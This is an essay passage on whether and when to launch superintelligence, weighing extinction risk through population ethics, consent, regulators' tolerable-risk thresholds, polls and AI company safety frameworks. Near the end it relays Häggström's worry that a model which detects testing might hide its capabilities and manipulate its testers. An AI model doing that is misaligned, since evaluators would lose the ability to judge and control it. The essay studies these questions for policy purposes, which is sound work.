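Bostrom's 2003 argument works best if humanity will be safe once it gets through the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad asks in *High risk, low reward* (2023) what follows if it won't be. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. The expected future is then worth only four more centuries. Halving this century's risk adds just half a century to that, because survivors would still face a 20 percent risk in every later century.

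By the same formula, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of human existence, compared with over ten million years in Bostrom's argument. If the risk were 2 percent per century, the same cut would be worth 50 years. So people who expect every century to be dangerous have less reason to prevent any one catastrophe, though many of them assume the opposite.

The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to stay alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left. Suppose humanity can lower this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, and that the risk will eventually fall to 0.01 percent per century. The reduction is worth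 160 centuries like the present one if the danger lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon, although some people expect humanity to become wiser or more united. He calculates that uniting the world would give a country with 5 percent of the world's population at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk, which is far too little. He also criticizes Aschenbrenner's original model because it treated consumption instead of technology as the source of the danger, and because safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one toward it.

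Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model, in which the hazard depends directly on technology, avoids his criticism of the earlier draft. That answers his complaint about consumption, but not his worry that each country will spend too little on safety because the benefits go mostly to others.

Binder assumes that AI itself could end the danger, a possibility Thorstad deliberately leaves out. Making the launch safer is enormously valuable if a successful launch would protect humanity for good. But if the world would stay just as dangerous afterward, the launch is one risk among many, and its effects on people alive in the next few generations matter relatively more. In that case, Thorstad's argument would bring the impersonal answer closer to the one in Bostrom's 2026 paper.

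### Objections to counting possible people

On the person-affecting view, nobody loses anything by never existing, so the 10²³ people who might live in space give us no reason to protect their future. The usual reply is that our choices also affect who will exist. A major policy changes when people meet and have children, so after a century or two everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't have existed without it. If the policy leaves those people with hard lives that are still worth living, it hasn't made any of them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to choose such a policy when a better one was available.

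Someone could argue that future suffering counts against a policy but future happiness doesn't count in its favor. This would explain why it is wrong to create a miserable child but fine not to create a happy one. But taken alone, this view would make extinction look attractive, because extinction would prevent all future suffering and the loss of future happiness wouldn't count against it.

The impersonal view also has the uncomfortable consequence that possible people can decide the answer even if each counts for very little. If each of the 10²³ people counted only a trillionth as much as someone alive today, together they would still outweigh the present population about 12 to one. Giving each possible person a small weight is therefore not much of a compromise, and one would have to limit their total weight to keep them from deciding everything.

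Because these numbers are so large, tiny probabilities can dominate the calculation. A planner who only maximized the expected number of lives would sacrifice everyone alive today to raise the chance of settling the supercluster by one in a trillion. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many take it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

But ignoring tiny probabilities is also dangerous, because a society that took a million one-in-a-million extinction risks would have a 63 percent chance of dying out. The disputed risks from AI are much larger than one in a trillion, and the case for waiting doesn't depend on the supercluster. At a launch risk of 10 percent, a planner who cares only about the next thousand years and accepts Binder's background hazard should wait another year if doing so lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 0.7 points required when only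 existing people count.

Another objection is that nobody can predict what today's choices will do in the distant future. Thorstad doubts, for instance, that institutions founded now to prevent catastrophes will have successors millions of years from now. The effects of extinction are easier to predict because they are permanent. That is a good reason to care about preventing extinction, but we would still need to know which policy would do that. A post on GiveWell's blog used a survey from a 2008 conference to compare the dangers of AI with the other dangers that AI might remove. The post found that speeding up AI could easily reduce the total risk, but that the answer depended heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate.

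No one can be sure that the future would be good. Bostrom said it assumes little to think future lives would be worth living, because most people think current lives usually are. It assumes more if an AI or a small group of people might control the future forever. People who are unsure about this have a reason to wait and learn more, since a launch may be impossible to undo even if everyone survives it.

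## Who may accept the risk for everyone, and where the limit could lie

Even a planner who weighed every life correctly would need the right to act on the result. Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence takes the risk for 8.3 billion people, hardly any of whom it has asked.

### The argument from consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the driver and the three passengers. The passengers decline. Häggström then considers Sam Altman in August 2025, deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back because, unlike the driver, Altman didn't know the odds, was risking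 everyone's life and asked almost nobody.

The taxi is a poor guide to cases where the gains are large, since GPT-5 could obviously do more good than saving five minutes. (OpenAI released it and humanity survived, but most 1 percent gambles end that way.)

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified to Congress on AI in 2023, blames governments. In February 2026 he said that letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being was "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). One bullet in six chambers gives about a 17 percent chance of death, which is within the ranges that Hinton and Amodei have given for the risk from AI. Bostrom rejected the comparison with roulette because a healthy person can decline to play, but nobody can opt out of the risk Russell describes.

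Exposing people to a risk of death without their consent can't always be wrong, because that would rule out driving a car. The argument against AI developers therefore needs more than its simplest version, which is that they act wrongly because they expose people to a risk of death without consent. Societies impose many such risks. People under a flight path never agreed to the chance of an aircraft hitting their house, and people near a nuclear power station can avoid the danger only by moving. The smallpox vaccine killed one or two in every million first-time recipients, and some governments made it compulsory. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine for a man who refused it.

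| Risk | Can the person refuse? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Yes | The patient |
| Compulsory vaccination | Sometimes, at a price | Legislators |
| Nuclear power station nearby | Only by moving away | A regulator under elected politicians |
| Aircraft overhead | Hardly | A regulator under elected politicians |
| Launch of a superintelligence | No | Mostly the developer |

The risks in the middle of the table are easier to defend because each person's chance of dying is tiny, the people who bear the risks usually share in the benefits, and voters can demand stricter rules after an accident. The owners of a superintelligence with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone might choose to share its benefits, but each person's chance of dying would be large, and if everyone died, no voters would be left to demand stricter rules. So the lack of individual consent doesn't make a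 launch impermissible by itself, but a large risk that a private company imposes without any public decision is very hard to excuse.

Häggström comes to a similar view. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that informed consent in medicine includes the right to opt out. If everyone had that right over large engineering projects, a single objector could stop any of them, and technological progress would end. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says we have nothing like this.

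A universal veto would also be unfair to people who want the launch. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure hasn't agreed to wait. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which gives the objector a stronger claim than the patient. But the patient still has a claim, and a vote would give both of them a say.

It is less clear who should vote. The leading companies are American, but Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. An American election could give the companies a mandate at home but would leave the other 96 percent with no more say than before. Only an international agreement could do better, but many of the governments that signed it would be unelected.

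Carissa Véliz writes in The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and she compares AI executives to the bankers of 2008. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bankers could expect to survive a crash, while the executives would die with everyone else in an extinction, though Véliz suspects that some of them think their fortunes and bunkers will protect them. She also warns that frightened people may give power to those who don't deserve it in return for a promise of safety, which is a reason to be wary of consent given in a panic.

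Britain has held a public discussion of this kind about nuclear power. In 1986, after an inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the country's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE did so two years later, invited comments, and revised the guidelines in 1992 after a second inquiry had examined them. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) leaves the final judgment to the people who bear the risk, acting through public debate and elected institutions with expert advice. The process took six years, which would be slow for a technology changing as fast as AI.

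### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if people will live with it in return for some benefit, provided somebody controls it and keeps trying to reduce it. This is a weaker standard than "acceptable", which means people are content to leave the risk as it is.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk imposed on the public for the wider good as intolerable at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and sets the limit for workers ten times as high. HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Its separate limit for disasters is that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should have a yearly probability of no more than 1 in 5,000. This limit is as much a political decision as a scientific one, because HSE based it on government ministers' judgment that the risks at Canvey Island, a cluster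 of industrial sites on the Thames, were just tolerable after improvements.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says they rarely matter in practice, because most industries keep risks far below them. In the late 1990s, for example, the public's yearly risk of dying from a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million.

Between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduces this rule to asking the operator of a chemical plant what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. The operator can reject a measure because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It suggested that a company near the limit of tolerable risk might have to spend up to ten times the value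 of the benefit, or about £16.5 million per death prevented.

This rule would greatly affect when to launch. If the planner who counted only existing people had to accept losses of up to ten times the benefit, a reduction in risk of 0.07 percentage points would justify waiting another year, instead of 0.7. However, HSE uses the factor of ten to weigh a company's money against people's lives. In the planner's case, waiting also loses lives, and it is hard to see why people who die during a delay should count for only a tenth as much as people who die in a failed launch.

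The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from a reactor with the risks people already face. Under its 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of fatal cancer. Accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year at the time, so the first limit is about one in two million a year. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes another 1986 guideline, under which a reactor's chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million a year.

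An early proposal from the NRC's advisory committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If we apply that as an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 separate deaths, and human extinction is about 96 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Jones's planner gives extinction no extra weight of this kind. The NRC left the weighting out of its final goals, and HSE's withdrawn guidance mentions research that questioned the idea.

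Aviation has the strictest figure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that any system failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour or less. Engineers originally derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Engineers then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate by 100.

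| Regulator | Event | Highest tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | Accident at one site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| NRC | Large release from one reactor | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| FAA | One kind of catastrophic system failure | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |

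### Ten percent in ten years

Hubinger's 10 percent risk over ten years, if spread evenly, is about 1.05 percent a year, or 105 times HSE's limit for the public. HSE's 1988 document estimates about the same yearly risk for someone who spends five hours every weekend solo rock climbing. People are free to take that risk, but no government would require the whole population to take it.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because HSE's limit is annual, while most of the danger from AI may come from a single launch. A person who lived at the limit for 80 years would have about a 0.8 percent chance of dying from the imposed risk. Even if we allowed a superintelligence launch to impose that whole lifetime's risk at once, a 10 percent risk would be more than 12 times too high.

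A successful launch of superintelligence might also lower people's other risks. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. If superintelligence would cure aging, a limit designed for chemical plants could be much too strict. Surgery patients accept risks that a factory's neighbors would not. But surgeons must usually have some evidence that an operation works, and nobody has demonstrated the benefits this argument depends on.

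On the other hand, HSE's limit for individuals assumes that other people will survive. One could try to correct for this by extending the limit for large accidents. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, an accident ten times as deadly should be a tenth as likely. If 50 deaths are tolerable at 1 in 5,000 a year, the death of 8.3 billion people would be tolerable at about one in 830 billion a year. Nobody could meet that standard, and even the risk from natural disasters might exceed it. HSE says its rule for large accidents applies directly only to major industrial sites, and this result is a good reason not to extend it to human extinction.

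HSE can check its figures against decades of deaths at work, while the 10 percent is one researcher's judgment. But the conclusion doesn't require that judgment to be very accurate. Hubinger would have to have overestimated the risk by a factor of more than 100 for it to fall within the yearly limit.

### Limits that people have stated

Few people who discuss the danger of AI say how much risk they would accept. Those who do are usually talking about different risks, such as the risk from a single model or from the whole development of AI.

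The oldest stated limit on extinction risk is probably from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. He told her it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Given the world's population at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

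Compton's colleagues never calculated a probability that he could compare with his limit. Their report argued that igniting the atmosphere was very unlikely, but concluded that the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström notices similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where OpenAI said the model probably couldn't copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed to understand the risk. OpenAI released the model, and the physicists went ahead with their test without knowing what we know now, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

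In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, Aaronson introduced the Faust parameter and put his own at about 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson thinks so many other things could wipe us out that the hope of AI preventing them is worth a risk of that size. We can test this with estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and about 9 percent for all dangers other than AI combined. On those figures, an AI with a 2 percent risk would make humanity safer if it removed a little over a fifth of the risk from other dangers. That seems possible for a friendly superintelligence, but it would be much harder if Ord's estimates are far too high.

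Häggström warns against applying a 2 percent limit to each new model. If every release carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. He says only that his own limit is far below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. A one-in-a-million risk would mean about 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product, but he doesn't want to forbid it on that basis alone, because he distrusts expected values when the probabilities are so small.

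In an online discussion about pausing AI, one participant would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each model. The participant guessed that GPT-5 would be about that dangerous, so accepted its release but wanted a pause afterward. The participant's reasons were similar to Aaronson's, but also included that curing aging was worth some risk. Another participant called this "wild" because it meant accepting 800,000 expected deaths per model. A third replied that any choice between dangers to the whole world involves huge numbers of lives on both sides. That is true, but weighing the two sides requires an estimate of the lives a new model would save.

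One critic in that discussion raised a more damaging objection about the other dangers, putting the yearly chance of nuclear war causing extinction at about six in a trillion. If that is even roughly right, preventing nuclear extinction can't justify a new model with a 1 in 10,000 risk, though preventing wars that people would survive still might.

| Who | Highest risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
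| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in 1,000,000 | The first nuclear test |
| Participant in the pause discussion | 1 in 10,000 | Each new model |
| Aaronson | 1 in 50 | AI development as a whole |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Well below 1 in 20 | AI development as a whole |
| *On extinction risk over time and AI* | Zero, with two exceptions | Any technology |

The participant's limit and Aaronson's are closer than they look, because two hundred models that each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk would add up to a total risk of about 2 percent. HSE's limit would allow only one model with that risk a year, from all companies combined.

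None of these limits is close to Bostrom's break-even result of 97 percent. Compton, Aaronson and the participant all tried to weigh real benefits, yet their limits differ by a factor of several thousand. But someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should object to the present course under any limit in the table.

### What the public wants

Polls can't replace a democratic decision, but they can show whether the companies have the public's tacit approval.

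Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025 to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The question is good because it states a drawback of each option, but it combines safety with data security, and some people may have been thinking mostly about the latter.

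In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who would permit a safe superintelligence and people who would permit none, and the phrase "proven safe" does not specify how much proof they would require.

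The British results are similar. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group. Eighty-seven percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60 percent wanted to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans.

Fewer people seem to worry about extinction than support slower AI development. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46 percent of American adults were somewhat or very concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The majorities for slower development probably include many people who worry mainly about jobs, fraud or children.

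These questions don't measure the highest probability of extinction people would accept, so we can't tell from them whether the public is closer to Compton or to Aaronson. They also leave out what people might lose by waiting. Support for a delay might fall if a question mentioned cures for cancer and aging, and rise if it mentioned a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. A useful survey would cover several probabilities and several benefits, and give people time to discuss them. Still, given the existing polls, the companies can't claim that the public has quietly agreed to the race.

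### Limits in law and company policy

The main laws on advanced AI define catastrophe by its size and leave out its probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. HSE's rule for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths but adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law has no such figure, so a company could comply with it while believing that its next model had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, as long as it published its procedures and followed them.

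The European Union has moved a little closer to setting a limit. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to justify the choice. They must describe levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability. Each company chooses its own limit, which is strange when the risk falls on other people. HSE, for example, doesn't let chemical companies decide how much risk of death they may impose on their neighbors.

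Company frameworks mostly rely on capabilities too. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to Häggström, OpenAI used it to test models in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act and improve without human help. OpenAI graded each area from low to critical, and the worst grade determined whether it could release the model. Anthropic and Google adopted similar frameworks. These grades measure what a model might help someone do, but not how likely a disaster is.

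xAI's framework of August 2025 does contain numbers. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests, for instance about making biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits are easy to measure, which is an advantage, but they are limits on test scores. Nobody knows what chance of catastrophe corresponds to a model that lies 49 percent of the time.

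Häggström doubts that capability tests can serve this purpose at all. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet. A model that detects it is being tested might hide its capabilities, and the company has to run a dangerous model internally before it can test it. A very persuasive model could then manipulate the testers. These problems are serious for any framework, and just as serious for one that uses probabilities, because the probabilities would depend on the same tests.

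### Whether to set a number

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung make the best-known case for numerical limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They distinguish a capability threshold, such as "the model can help a novice make a biological weapon", from a risk threshold, which limits the risk itself. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that added more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage.

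They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because nobody can estimate the risk reliably yet. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. They would prefer that regulators eventually set the limits.

At present, a company can call a model's risk acceptable without anyone knowing whether it means one in a million or one in ten. Requiring it to state a numerical limit before it has a finished product would be an improvement, even if the numbers were rough. The company couldn't so easily raise the limit afterward, when a delay would cost billions, and outsiders could ask why the limit is 1 percent and not 0.01 percent.

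One objection is that people treat limits as permission. If the law allowed each launch a 0.1 percent risk, a company at 0.09 percent might stop spending on safety. The obvious remedy is the duty HSE imposes to keep reducing even a tolerable risk. Separate limits for each company could also allow far too much risk in total. Ten developers who each made one launch at 0.1 percent would together impose a risk of about 1 percent, so a government would need to set a total limit and divide it among them, as some governments do with pollution permits.

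The more basic objection is that a limit is useless if nobody can tell whether a company is under it. No forecasting record could confirm an estimate of 1 in 10,000, and a company that needed a low number could probably find an expert to supply one. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent, the developer estimates 0.05 percent and outside evaluators estimate 5 percent. The evidence may not show who is right. In that case, the burden of proof matters far more than whether the limit is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The developer must wait if it has to prove that the launch is safe, but it can go ahead if the government has to prove that the launch is dangerous.

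Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who would restrict them. Most safety regulation puts the burden on the maker, at least for products that could kill many people. Airlines can't fly a new aircraft until its manufacturer has shown that it meets the standards. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an aircraft regulator knows what a crash is and how one happens, and that a developer can't be expected to disprove every imaginable disaster. That reply is fair for an ordinary chatbot, but less so for a system whose own developers think it might kill everyone.

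Other regulators have faced probabilities they couldn't trust. In 1990 the NRC decided that its risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Its advisers had suggested using the safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, not to approve or reject particular reactors. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. It requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. For some emergency evacuation equipment, it replaced probabilities with requirements for particular design features or reliability tests, because an evacuation can happen in too many ways.

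A government could regulate superintelligence in the same way. It might adopt a public goal, perhaps between HSE's 0.1 percent per decade and Aaronson's 2 percent, and use it to judge how strict the rules should be. Companies would then have to meet concrete requirements, such as independent testing, secure computers and several safeguards that don't all fail together. The lower end suits people who doubt the benefits or think the public hasn't agreed to the gamble, and the upper end suits those who expect AI to prevent other catastrophes.

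The weak point is the link between the requirements and the goal. The FAA can time how long people take to get out of a cabin, but nobody can yet run a comparable test on a superintelligence. A developer could therefore meet every requirement and still pose a risk far above the limit.
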